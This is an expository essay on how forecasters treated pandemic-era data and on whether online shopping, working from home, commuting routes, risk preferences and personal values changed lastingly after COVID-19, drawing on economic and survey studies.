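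Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend the simpler course of dropping March to June 2020 from the training data and keeping the later months. They had published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using an 11-series model with coefficients estimated on data up to January 2020. The extreme months still affected the forecasts, because each forecast started from the latest figures for unemployment and output. Dropping months from training only keeps them from changing the model's estimates of how the economy usually moves.

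The forecasts were poor in the second quarter of 2020. In April the available data did not yet show how deep the recession was, and by June the model was projecting the enormous shocks too far into the future. From July on, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median forecast in a survey of professional forecasters. Schorfheide and Song also tried Lenza and Primiceri's scaling in their own model. The central forecasts were similar, but the ranges were unreasonably wide because the estimated volatility declined slowly.

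That result only moderately favours dropping the months. A range can be too wide in hindsight and still have been sensible in summer 2020, when nobody knew whether there would be a vaccine or another lockdown. The 17 monthly forecasts also cover a single crisis, so they are not 17 independent tests. Lenza and Primiceri's 2020 abstract warned that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), softened this to "may underestimate".

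The two pairs of researchers hardly differ on the coefficients. *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020) had already observed that both approaches in effect discard the pandemic months, and it argued for a more flexible model that automatically determines how to treat them. Another option is to mark those months, as *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) does by adding a COVID-19 variable to the VAR, much as the electricity researchers added mobility data.

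In an ordinary regression, giving April 2020 its own marker produces the same other coefficients as dropping the month, because the marker absorbs whatever was unusual about it. A single marker for all lockdown weeks keeps more information, because the model can still use the differences among those weeks. But it assumes that every lockdown has the same effect, which is doubtful if people and firms had adapted by the second one.

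Companies with many products cannot decide how to treat pandemic data one series at a time. *Large-scale enterprise revenue forecasting in action* (Xu, Cinar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at the German manufacturer Bosch that forecasts more than two million monthly financial series a year ahead. It includes a Transformer, a neural network that calculates how much weight, or attention, to give each part of the past. The researchers added a module that adjusts this attention for the COVID-19 period, and they combine the Transformer's forecasts with those from other models. In principle, attention can vary between series, so the system could disregard a month for one product and still use it for another. The abstract describes the combined forecasts as robust but gives no error figures, so it is hard to judge how much the adjustment contributed.

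### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters still have to choose how to treat these months, because a model fitted today on ten years of data includes all of 2020. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) adapts Lenza and Primiceri's scaling to quarterly European data, but estimates a separate scaling factor for each quarter from the start of 2020. The estimated volatility was highest in the first half of 2020 and rose again in early 2021, a pattern that a steady decline cannot reproduce. The decay factor was about 0.98, which means the extra volatility would shrink by only 2 percent a quarter and take more than eight years to halve. The 20 percent a month that Lenza and Primiceri assumed in 2020 was therefore far too fast for these data, while Schorfheide and Song had found their own estimate too slow for the United States.

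Some researchers now report accuracy separately for the pandemic. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) compares its models in normal times, in the global financial crisis, and in 2020 and 2021. A single average over all the years could hide large differences, since a model's accuracy in two extreme quarters can determine whether it ranks first overall.

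*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) predicts infections with a model that takes the strictness of government policy as an input and estimates how far people comply. Because data on new policies are scarce, the model assumes that compliance rises with perceived risk, changes smoothly and cannot jump far in a day. When policy shifted, the model's error grew by 53 percent, while the error of the neural networks used for comparison grew by 1,142 percent, to about 12 times its earlier size. Although this result is for infections rather than demand, similar assumptions could limit how far a few unusual weeks move a sales or electricity forecast.

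Pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, are large models that their developers have trained on many series from different fields. A user supplies the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without training anything. The developers, rather than the user, now choose which pandemic months the model learns from, but the user still chooses whether to include those months in the history. If a hotel supplies its bookings from 2019 to 2021, the model receives a collapse and a partial recovery with no explanation of either, unless it also accepts an input for lockdowns.

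Testing such a model on 2020 is also difficult. If its training data include other series from that spring, it may have learned that many things fell in April 2020 and recovered later, which no forecaster knew at the time. A low error on French electricity demand for those weeks would then be weak evidence of how the model would handle the next shock. A fair test needs a shock that happened after the training data end.

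## 2021 to 2026: which behaviour lasted and who misjudged it

In spring 2020, companies had to decide how much to expand, although no forecasting method could predict from past data how long the new behaviour would last. Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, expanded on a bet that online shopping's share of spending "would permanently leap ahead by 5 or even 10 years", as chief executive Tobi Lütke put it in a memo to staff that Fortune reported in July 2022. By then the bet had failed, and Shopify was cutting 10 percent of its workforce, nearly 1,000 people.

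Shopify's revenue growth had peaked at 110 percent a year in early 2021, according to The Logic's *Shopify lays off 10 per cent of staff*. In the first quarter of 2022, merchants sold $43.2 billion of goods through its software, more than twice as much as two years earlier but only 15.8 percent more than a year earlier. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Cuts Workforce 10% as Ecommerce Demand Cools* quotes Lütke as writing that the split between online and physical shops was returning to roughly what pre-pandemic data would have suggested. Earlier that month, Amazon had announced it would delay or cancel 16 warehouse openings in the United States.

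Lütke also explained in the memo that Shopify could not know whether the leap was permanent, but that if there was a chance it was, the company had to grow to match. Preparing for an unlikely outcome can make sense if being too small would do more harm than being too large. Shopify did not say what odds it had assumed, so it is hard to judge whether expanding was a bad decision at the time or a reasonable one that turned out badly.

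Zillow, an American property website, blamed forecasting when it closed its house-buying business in November 2021. It had been buying homes directly from their owners and reselling them, so it had to predict prices some months ahead. Zillow Group (2021) announced that home prices were far less predictable than it had expected. It reduced the book value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes that summer than it now expected to sell them for, and it planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce. According to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021), chief executive Rich Barton told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". He mentioned the pandemic, labour shortages and imbalances between supply and demand. These statements do not explain how the forecasts worked or why they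 failed, and house prices depend on much more than buyers' habits, so Zillow's losses are weak evidence of which pandemic behaviour lasted.

### Online spending in 47 economies

Card payments provide a much broader test of Shopify's assumption. *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022, revised October 2023) uses Mastercard payments from January 2018 to April 2023 in 47 economies where Mastercard has more than 20 percent of the card market. It calculates online spending as a share of all Mastercard spending each month. It counts a payment as online if the card was not present at the point of sale, which includes telephone and mail orders. The data do not include cash.

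The researchers estimated what would have happened without the pandemic by fitting a straight line to each economy's online shares in 2018 and 2019 and extending it to April 2023. On average, the online share was 57 percent above its 2019 level at the peak and 16 percent above its pre-pandemic level in April 2023. The trend line had predicted a rise of about 15 percent by then, so the share was only about 1 percent of its pre-pandemic level above the trend.

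The "peak" here is the month when an economy had the most new COVID-19 cases, which for most economies was in early 2022. The online share may have peaked in a different month. In American retail, for example, it peaked shortly after the pandemic began.

The simple average also gives Barbados as much weight as the United States. When Alcedo and colleagues weighted economies by their Mastercard spending, the online share was 3.1 percentage points above trend at the peak and 0.6 points above it in April 2023, about a fifth of the peak gap.

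Individual economies varied much more than the average suggests. Of the 44 with published figures, 17 were still above trend in April 2023. On a scale where the pre-pandemic share is 100, Bahrain was 60 points above trend, Italy was 24 above, and the United States and the United Kingdom were each 6 above, while Malaysia was 23 below. A forecaster who assumed a return to trend would have been about right for the group but badly wrong for some countries.

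The table gives the percentage of spending that was online in several sectors. The trend column is the April 2023 share minus its reported gap from trend.

| | 2019 | Peak | April 2023 | Trend for April 2023 | Gap from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 35.9 | 46.4 | 43.9 | 43.3 | +0.6 |
| Car rental | 30.2 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 33.9 | +6.9 |
| Clothing stores | 22.7 | 78.0 | 35.1 | 29.4 | +5.7 |
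| Drug stores | 10.3 | 19.4 | 16.8 | 11.3 | +5.4 |
| Electrical appliances | 45.7 | 78.5 | 59.2 | 55.0 | +4.2 |
| Health care | 34.4 | 58.0 | 40.6 | 39.3 | +1.2 |
| Restaurants and bars | 7.3 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 16.5 | −0.2 |
| Hotels | 38.7 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 62.4 | −9.7 |

Retail as a whole was 1.4 points below trend, even though clothing, drug stores and appliances were well above it. Hardware stores and several other kinds of shop had fallen below their trends.

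### How much depends on the straight line

The online share of spending across all categories rose by 10.5 points from 2019 to its peak, and in April 2023 it was still 8 points above its 2019 level. Alcedo and colleagues describe the surge as temporary because the trend line had also risen by more than 7 points by then, or about 2 points a year.

The researchers estimated that slope from 24 months of data and extended it over the next 40 months. Nobody can observe how fast the share would have grown without the pandemic, and the estimated lasting effect depends on the rate assumed. With growth of 1 point a year, the share would have reached about 39.7 percent by April 2023, and the lasting effect would be about 4 points instead of 0.6. With growth of 2.5 points a year, the actual share would be about 1.5 points below trend.

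How much of the increase in restaurants' online share counts as a lasting effect of the pandemic depends on the assumed trend line. The share more than doubled between 2019 and April 2023, but it would also have done so on trend, because online ordering was already growing fast in 2018 and 2019. If that growth had been about to slow down, much of the increase would count as a lasting effect. Hotels' online share rose by 14 points, while the trend implied a rise of nearly 24 points in under four years. A straight-line trend also cannot continue indefinitely, since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, and the researchers had to cap the trend in sectors such as mail order that were already close to that limit.

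The same figures may explain why Shopify's bet looked plausible. The online share of retail had been growing by about 1.7 points a year, and at its peak it was 11.4 points above its 2019 level, equal to nearly seven years of growth at the old rate. By April 2023, it was only 4.9 points above the 2019 level, equal to about three years of growth, although almost four years had passed.

### Lockdowns, transfers and learning to shop online

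Alcedo and colleagues also examined what accompanied monthly changes in the online share's gap from trend in 43 economies. They measured restrictions using Google's data on time spent at home. When that time rose by one percentage point, the online share rose by about 0.4 points relative to trend. More generous government support had no clear effect by itself, but it was associated with larger online shares when people were staying at home more. The researchers attribute this to transfers giving households money that they could mostly spend online during restrictions.

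These are correlations, but they fit a temporary adaptation, a change in behaviour that reverses when the circumstances behind it do. Many commentators had instead expected that people and firms would learn to trade online during lockdowns and continue afterwards because they knew how.

To test this, the researchers calculated the shares of active consumers who had bought online, and of active firms that had sold online, at least once since the data began. Both shares kept rising while online spending fell back towards trend, so a lack of online skills had probably not held spending down. But a consumer who bought online once in April 2020 counts as capable from then on, so these measures rise almost automatically and reveal little about how well people learned. The estimated effect of firms' capability was positive in some regressions and negative in another. Alcedo and colleagues conclude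 that there is little evidence of learning effects, but this does not rule them out.

### Why the first version read differently

The first version of the working paper, *E-commerce During Covid* (Cavallo, Mishra and Spilimbergo, 2022), appeared in January 2022. It also found that the overall surge was fading, but it emphasised a widening gap between economies with high and low online spending, and a longer-lasting shift in retail and restaurants. By April 2023, both sectors were slightly below trend.

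The main difference is the data available. According to *Pandemic's E-commerce Surge Proves Less Persistent, More Varied* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022), the early analysis stopped in September 2021, when dining and some other in-person activities had not fully recovered. Restaurants' online share was still high partly because fewer people than usual were dining in. Brazil was among the countries above trend in that analysis but was 11 points below trend by April 2023.

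The levels also differ because the early analysis scaled the card data to represent all consumer spending. On that basis, the online share was 10.3 percent in 2019, 14.9 percent at the peak and 12.2 percent in 2021. The revised paper's 35.9 percent for 2019 is a share of card spending, which leaves out rent, most car purchases and all cash purchases.

### Working from home

Working from home, by contrast, remained far above its old trend. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2023), in *The Evolution of Work from Home*, estimate that Americans did about 7 percent of full paid workdays at home in 2019, 61.5 percent at the 2020 peak and 28 percent in June 2023. The newest figure, from Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) in *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, is about 26 percent for July 2026. They compare the lasting increase to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic rate, which implies a trend of roughly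 half a percentage point a year. Extending that trend from 2019 would give about 10 percent for 2026. An analyst who discarded the pandemic months and relied on earlier data, as some macroeconomists did, would therefore have predicted online spending well but greatly underestimated working from home.

The figures come from a monthly online survey that began in May 2020. People who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other workers, and so more likely to work remotely. But a separate Census Bureau survey gave the same 28 percent in 2023. *Measuring Work from Home* (Buckman, Barrero and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the disagreement between surveys disappears when they define working from home the same way and cover the same people.

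The level has not been completely stable. Among graduates with a four-year degree, the share of workdays spent at home fell from 34.8 percent in 2023 to 30.8 percent in the first months of 2026. The share of full-time employees working entirely on site rose from 59 percent in the first half of 2023 to 62 percent over the year to August 2026, while the share dividing the week between home and workplace fell from 29 to 26 percent. The remaining 12 percent in the later period were fully remote. Monthly estimates are noisy, so one month's rise or fall means little. In *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), they range from 24.5 to 27.3 percent between November 2025 and March 2026.

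In April 2021, when much of the emergency behaviour was still in place, Barrero, Bloom and Davis published *Why Working from Home Will Stick*. Using surveys of more than 30,000 Americans, they forecast that Americans would work 20 percent of full workdays from home after the pandemic, compared with 5 percent before it. This was somewhat too low, but much more accurate than predicting either a return to the old trend or a continuation of the 2020 level.

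They gave five reasons:

- Working from home had gone better than people expected.
- Workers and firms had invested in equipment and skills for it.
- It carried much less stigma.
- Some people still worried about crowds and infection.
- The pandemic had led to new technology that supported remote work.

None of these requires workers to care more about family or free time than they did in 2019, although Barrero and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the pandemic might also have left workers with a greater desire to work from home.

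The share of days worked at home is also a poor measure of what workers want, because employers set many of the limits. Americans who have worked from home at some point since 2020 would like roughly half a day more at home each week than they get. In 2022, the share of car makers' engineering job advertisements that allowed some remote work was zero at Tesla, 8 percent at Ford, 23 percent at General Motors and 45 percent at Honda. It had been close to zero at all four in 2019. Davis (2025), in *The Big Shift in Working Arrangements*, reports that rates of working from home are highest in English-speaking countries and lowest in Asia.

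### Why behaviour can last without a change in values

The car makers' advertisements show one way behaviour can outlast an emergency. If a company allowed remote work in 2020 and never withdrew permission, its employees' circumstances still differ from those of 2019, even though the virus no longer keeps them at home. Their behaviour would probably change again if the company required them to come in every day.

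Equipment has a similar effect. Suppose that in 2019 someone needed a $600 desk and screen to work at home one day a week, and decided that this wasn't worth the money. In 2020 they had to buy them anyway. By 2022 the $600 was spent, so they only had to compare a day at home with a day at the office. They may have chosen home every Friday while valuing both as they did before. The same applies to a shop that has paid for a website or a firm that has trained its managers to run remote teams.

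Habit, which economists call state dependence, means that doing something makes a person more likely to do it again. Suppose a shopper has a 20 percent chance of buying groceries online if the previous purchase was in a store, and a 70 percent chance if it was online. In the long run, the shopper buys online 40 percent of the time. A lockdown then forces every purchase online. Once stores reopen, the chance of buying online is 70 percent for the first purchase, 55 percent for the second, 47.5 percent for the third and about 44 percent for the fourth.

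A habit like this slows the return to the old behaviour but does not prevent it, because the excess over 40 percent halves each time the person shops. Stronger habits fade more slowly, and some may be strong enough to keep people in a new routine indefinitely. Working from home has declined only slightly since 2023, so a habit that fades within weeks or months cannot explain why it has lasted.

An emergency can also lead people to try something new and find that they prefer it. Their beliefs about the options change, while their values stay the same. Unlike a habit that fades, what they learn can change their behaviour permanently, even after a very short disruption.

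### A two-day strike on the London Underground

Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) studied such learning in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, using a London Underground strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 that closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. By the morning of 7 February every station was open again, so anyone who still took a new route was choosing it over the old one.

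The working-paper version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), describes how they followed 18,113 commuters by the numbers on their travel cards. These commuters travelled between 7 and 10 am on every non-strike weekday from 19 January to 15 February, and on at least one of the strike days. A commuter's usual journey was their most common pair of entry and exit stations before the strike. The researchers estimated this equation:

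dᵢₜ = αᵢ + β·postₜ + γ·(postₜ × treatedᵢ) + εᵢₜ

Here dᵢₜ is 1 if commuter i made the usual journey on day t and 0 otherwise, αᵢ accounts for some commuters being more regular than others, and postₜ is 1 after the strike. The variable treatedᵢ is 1 for commuters who had to try something else during the strike, and εᵢₜ is random variation. β measures changes that affected everyone, such as the weather, and γ measures how much more the treated commuters changed than the rest. This method is called difference-in-differences.

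The researchers counted everyone who departed from their usual journey during the strike as treated. After the strike, this group's probability of making their usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points relative to everyone else's (γ = −0.057). Among the 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, the share making a different journey on 14 February was 5.4 points higher in the treated group. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) summarises this as around one commuter in 20 staying with a new route.

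That figure may be too high. Commuters partly chose whether to change their usual journey during the strike, and those who did may have been more flexible anyway. Station closures were outside their control, and when the researchers compared commuters by whether their usual entry or exit station closed, the difference was only 2.6 points. That estimate may be too low, because it doesn't count people as affected if they had to change route when a station in the middle of their journey closed. The data also end about a week after the strike, so they cannot show how many people kept their new routes for months.

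The evidence that commuters had learned something is fairly strong. Two days is very little time to form a habit, and some commuters alternated between the old and new routes before settling on one. The effect was generally stronger among people who lived where the official map distorts distances most, and among people whose usual line was slow.

Someone can be sensible and still miss a better route, because trying a new one has a cost. A standard rule from search theory is to try an unfamiliar option only if

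c < E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the cost of trying it, z is the value of the current option and x is the unknown value of the new one. The right-hand side is the expected gain, which counts bad outcomes as zero because the person can go back. Suppose trying a new route costs £10 in time and trouble, and there is a 5 percent chance that it will be worth £100 more than the old one. The expected gain is £5, so nobody tries it. If a strike then forces 1,000 such commuters to do so, about 50 will keep the new route, although none of them wants anything different from a journey than before.

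Larcom and colleagues think that real commuters try new routes less often than this rule recommends. Treated commuters' journeys came to take about 1 percent less time relative to other people's, or 20 seconds less each way. The researchers value this saving at about £380 over four years, far more than trying another route for a day could plausibly cost. The estimated saving is less convincing than the evidence that people switched, because more than half of it comes from other commuters' journeys getting longer. Also, if only one treated commuter in 20 changed route, each person who switched would have had to save more than six minutes on an average journey of 32 minutes to produce the estimated saving.

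### Why working from home lasted and the online surge did not

Learning may explain part of the difference between remote work and online shopping. Before the pandemic, a shopper could try ordering online alone on any evening, so many people probably already knew how much they liked it. An office worker who wanted to find out whether their job could be done from home needed permission, as well as colleagues and clients who were willing to meet by video. In 2020, they all had to try it at once, and Barrero and colleagues argue that this produced information that had been hard or impossible to get before.

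Their surveys support this account. Most American workers reported being more productive at home than they had expected, and employers planned more remote days for those who had been most pleasantly surprised. In the latest abstract of *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, Barrero and colleagues estimate that forced experimentation accounts for over 90 percent of the rise in working from home since 2019. That percentage comes from an economic model fitted to the survey answers, so it is much less direct evidence than a record of which station someone used. It depends on the model's assumptions and on workers judging their own productivity accurately.

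Online spending fits the explanation only partly. Drug stores had a low online share in 2019 and stayed well above trend, as expected if many customers had been trying something new. But restaurants started with an even lower share and returned to trend, while car rental, where almost a third of spending was already online, had the largest lasting gain.

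## Did people's values change?

Early in the pandemic, several public figures predicted a dramatic shift towards new values, as Dennis, Ishmaev and colleagues recall in *Values for a Post-Pandemic Future* (2022). Shopping and commuting records can't test that prediction, because people may keep a new routine out of habit or because they have learned that it suits them. But a few research teams had measured people's preferences or values before 2020 and asked the same questions again once the virus had spread.

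### Small bets before and during lockdown

Economists measure attitudes to risk by offering people bets for real money. The experimenter fixes the odds and prizes, so a participant's beliefs about the virus or the economy should not affect which bet looks best, whereas those beliefs can affect ordinary spending.

Angrisani, Cipriani and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Preferences at the Time of COVID-19*, tested 48 London traders and portfolio managers and 60 students in February and March 2019, and again between 9 and 21 April 2020. Participants chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box paid 20 pence, but one hidden box wiped out all the earnings. Someone who opens k boxes earns on average 0.20k × (1 − k/100) pounds, which is highest at 50 boxes (£5). Opening 40 lowers the average to £4.80 but raises the chance of keeping the money from 50 to 60 percent, so people who dislike risk open fewer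 than 50.

The average number of boxes was 46.4 in 2019 and 48.0 in lockdown, a difference that chance could easily produce. Angrisani and colleagues conclude that the market turmoil of March 2020 came only from changes in investors' beliefs about the future, not in their willingness to take risks. Their experiment had 48 professionals playing for about £4 each, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

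Many participants' choices changed even though the average was stable. About 30 percent of participants opened at least five fewer boxes than in 2019, and 40 percent opened at least five more. The correlation between participants' two choices was only 0.32. Either many people's attitudes changed in opposite directions, or the task measures attitudes imprecisely. A comparison group tested twice in ordinary years would have helped distinguish these explanations.

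Drichoutis and Nayga (2021), in *On the stability of risk and time preferences amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected 1,008 sets of answers from 495 students in Athens, most of whom took part more than once. The first wave was in early 2019 and the second in early 2020. The third began on 23 March 2020, the first day of Greece's curfew, and continued for almost a month after the curfew eased on 4 May. The students chose between two lotteries at a time, and between a smaller sum soon (€60 or €90) and a larger sum 190 days later.

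From the lottery choices, Drichoutis and Nayga estimated how much satisfaction U a student gets from a sum of money M:

U(M) = M^(1−r)/(1−r)

A student with r = 0 cares only about average winnings, and a higher r means a stronger dislike of risk. The choices between earlier and later payments gave a discount rate of roughly 22 percent a year, so €122 in a year was about as attractive as €100 now. Neither risk aversion nor patience changed significantly between the waves, or after the first case, the first death, the start of the curfew or its end. However, Greece had few infections that spring, and students could shelter at home more easily than nurses or shop workers.

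### Why the Wuhan results look different

*How the onset of the Covid-19 pandemic impacted pro-social behaviour* (Shachat, Walker and Wei, 2021) found changes. It compared 206 Wuhan University students tested in May 2019 with 396 others tested in five waves after Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January 2020.

To measure trust, the researchers gave a student 8 yuan and let them send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to send back. To measure generosity, they let a student share 5 yuan with someone who had no say in the matter. In the cooperation game, two students each earned 6 yuan if both cooperated and 3 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student earned nothing and the other earned 9.

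In the risk task, students chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 3 or 9 yuan and each of nine sure amounts, evenly spaced from 3 to 9 yuan. The later a student switched to the sure amount, the higher their score and the greater their willingness to take risks. In another version, students weren't told the odds.

| | May 2019 | 24–26 Jan 2020 | 4–6 Feb | 7–8 Feb | 21–22 Feb | 6–7 Mar |
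|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan sent in trust game (of 8) | 3.39 | 1.75 | 4.95 | 3.60 | 3.66 | 4.43 |
| Yuan given away (of 5) | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Students who cooperated | 31% | 49% | 46% | 39% | 32% | 49% |
| Risk score, known odds | 4.45 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.26 | 4.71 | 4.95 |
| Risk score, hidden odds | 4.49 | 4.15 | 3.93 | 4.18 | 4.41 | 4.47 |

Trust halved in the first days of lockdown but was above its old level less than two weeks later. In the wave of 7 and 8 February, just after the death of Li Wenliang, a doctor known in China as a whistleblower, trust and willingness to take risks were both lower than a few days before. Only about 20 students per wave played the sender in the trust game, so some of the later changes may be due to chance. The team's short companion paper, *The Impact of an Epidemic*, reports that the outbreak raised trust at first, which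 seems inconsistent with the late-January figure of 1.75 yuan.

The disagreement over risk is smaller than it looks. Across all five waves, the Wuhan score for known odds rose from 4.45 to 4.71. The difference is worth about 0.2 yuan, or three American cents, and is roughly a fifth of the usual spread between students. A shift of the same relative size in London would have been about three boxes. Angrisani and colleagues calculate that they needed a shift of at least 4.5 boxes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The same small increase in risk-taking could have occurred in both cities, but only the larger Wuhan study would have been likely to detect it.

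The Wuhan comparison also involves different people before and after. The 2019 group had more women and more economics students, and although Shachat and colleagues adjusted for this, the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore retested 92 of the original students on 15 and 16 February. Their average score for known odds barely changed, from 4.49 to 4.51, but their score for hidden odds fell from 4.50 to 4.05, which means they had become warier of them. New students tested around the same time also scored close to the 2019 level for known odds, so we can't tell from the retest whether the higher scores in other weeks were real. The greater wariness of hidden odds is more convincing because it appeared in both the returning students and the new ones.

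Researchers tested a panel of 539 Beijing students in October 2019, December 2019 and March 2020. According to *Anti-social behaviour and economic decision-making*, students more exposed to the outbreak became more anti-social, but their other preferences were largely stable. Shachat and colleagues point out that the last wave took place in mid-March, when the strictest measures were easing, and that very few of the students were in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan. They also note that the students who dropped out of the panel had been less risk-averse than those who stayed.

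The choice of mathematical model can also affect the result. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a study in which Atlanta students went from roughly risk-neutral to risk-averse. Drichoutis and Nayga note that this change appears in a model that allows for people misjudging probabilities, but not in the standard one.

### Preferences that move with the news

Daily data suggest another reason why studies disagree. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (Goossens, 2022) used daily measurements from 2,266 people in the Netherlands during 2020. Risk aversion and patience moved with the daily change in COVID-19 hospital admissions, although their averages over each survey wave looked stable. An earlier version of the study, *COVID-19 Crisis*, estimated that a large jump in admissions lowered the annual discount rate from 4.3 to 2.6 percent. Researchers who test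 people over six weeks will average out such swings, but they may mistake a swing for a lasting change if they test only on two days when admissions jump.

Drichoutis and Nayga distinguish between unconditionally stable preferences, which stay the same, and conditionally stable preferences, which respond to circumstances in a constant way. Someone who becomes more cautious whenever hospital admissions rise, and relaxes whenever they fall, has conditionally stable preferences. If the pandemic had caused a lasting change, that person would still be more cautious after admissions fell.

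Few experiments lasted long enough to test whether people's values changed. In *The effect of the COVID-19 crisis on economic and social preferences*, researchers gave paid tasks to a broad Dutch sample over a year that included two lockdowns and found preferences remarkably stable. But *COVID-19 and economic preferences* (2022) found that cab drivers in Lima, especially those aged 50 or older, had become more patient and more willing to take risks nearly a year into the pandemic. The two results are compatible, since Lima's drivers and Dutch households had very different years.

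Changes in behaviour can also last longer than changes in general attitudes. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase in social distancing*, published in 2022, compares people from Hubei with people from the rest of China. Those from Hubei continued to keep more distance from others, but the two groups did not differ in the box task, which measures attitudes to risk. A belief that crowds are dangerous would explain this without any change in how much people dislike risk.

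### What Australians said mattered to them

A value is broader than an attitude to bets. Most surveys of values during the pandemic used the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which treats values as goals that guide people's lives. *Basic human values during the COVID-19 outbreak* lists his ten basic values in four groups:

- **Conservation:** security, conformity and tradition
- **Openness to change:** self-direction, stimulation and hedonism
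- **Self-transcendence:** benevolence and universalism, which means concern for all people and for nature
- **Self-enhancement:** power and achievement

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together, and when one value rises, the opposite one tends to fall, so someone who starts to care more about security would be expected to care less about independence. In one common questionnaire, respondents read 21 short descriptions of people, such as someone who values safe surroundings, and rate how much each person is like them.

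*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of Australians' values from 2017 to 2020. The 2020 surveys covered 2,321 people in April and 1,442 in November and December. All four groups of values were stable from 2017 to 2019. By April 2020, conservation values had become more important to people and openness to change less important. By the end of the year, openness had recovered but self-transcendence had become less important. Values changed more among people who worried more about the pandemic.

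In a summary for general readers, Daniel and colleagues add that conservation values had not returned to their old level by late 2020, and that self-enhancement never changed. Openness recovered unevenly. Independence and intellectual interests gained importance, while pleasure and enjoyment remained less important than before.

The three earlier waves make this stronger evidence than most, because if ageing alone made Australians more conservative, the trend should have been visible between 2017 and 2019. Other events between the 2019 survey and April 2020, such as Australia's severe bushfires that summer, could also have contributed. The link with worry about the virus suggests the pandemic mattered, but anxious people may also react more strongly to other bad news.

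The sample shrank by 38 percent between April and the end of the year, which can change the average rating by itself. Suppose 500 people rate safety 4 and another 500 rate it 5, for an average of 4.5. If 300 people from the first group and 80 from the second stop answering, the average rises to about 4.7 although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers removes this error, but the result is still biased if the people whose values changed most were also the most likely to keep answering.

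The study is also limited by the date of its last wave, December 2020, when Australia's borders were still closed and people were still living with the emergency. The shift had persisted for eight months by then, but it could have been either a lasting change in values or a temporary adaptation to conditions that had not yet ended.

### Did the shifts reverse?

Bojanowska and colleagues found that security and caring for others had become more important to people in Poland two weeks into the first lockdown, as summarized in *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024). Both increases had diminished by the fourth week, but independent thinking, following rules and tolerance were still more important than before.

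Potocan and Nedelko (2023), in *How personal values follow the societal lockdown due to COVID-19*, surveyed 85 Slovenian business students before, during and after lockdown, so they could detect a reversal. The average ratings of all four groups of values fell during lockdown, and conservation and self-transcendence returned close to their earlier levels afterwards. The four groups can't all have become less important relative to each other. A student who lowers security from 5 to 4 and adventure from 3 to 2 still rates security two points higher, and may have been tired or gloomy when filling in the form.

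In the Netherlands, the European Values Study's *Values and CoronaVirus Crisis* reports that values were largely stable among people who answered the same questions in 2017 and May 2020. Their support for political institutions had risen, however, as it often does when a country faces a threat. In Austria, by contrast, the University of Salzburg's *Changing Values. The Rise in Conservatism in the Corona Crisis* (2021) reports that conservatism grew among people surveyed annually during the first year of the pandemic.

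*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* (2025) compares surveys from 2018 and 2022 and finds no significant change in security, conformity or tradition. Self-direction fell by 0.28 points, universalism by 0.15 and the two measures of benevolence by about 0.10 each. The fall in concern for others resembles the Australian result, but politics, prices and ageing over those four years could also have contributed. There was no survey in 2019 or 2020, so the data can't show when the decline began.

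A 24-country survey found a shift in the opposite direction from the Australian survey. Glocalities' *Two faces of Covid-19 impact* reports that the pandemic strengthened progressive ideals among people it surveyed twice. Its baseline is doubtful because the first interviews ran from 23 January to 11 March 2020, when many respondents had already been reading about the virus for weeks.

The surveys offer some evidence that people valued security and order more in 2020, but none that this shift was both worldwide and lasting. Very few of the surveys followed the same people until after restrictions ended.

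### Which kind of change?

TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* lists five types of value change that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his team have identified. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did in the past century. An existing value can become relevant to something new, as health did when wind turbines turned out to affect it. People can also change how they rank the values they already hold, which is the kind of change Schwartz's surveys are designed to detect.

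van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro (2022), in *COVID-19 and Changing Values*, looked for changes in the news. They separate personal values, which belong to an individual, from social values, which are shared standards that people use to justify what they do, and from moral values, which express what is actually good. News articles mostly reflect social values. The researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to estimate how many articles touched on each of 11 values.

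Among 91,180 Reuters articles from January 2016 to March 2020, the share about health and safety jumped from under 10 percent to over 50 percent in three months. The shares about privacy, democracy and equality fell well below their usual range. In separate collections of COVID-19 articles from six countries, the share about health and safety dropped to about 40 percent by the second quarter of 2020, while the shares about privacy and democracy rose. Van de Poel and colleagues conclude that the long-term effects may well be limited.

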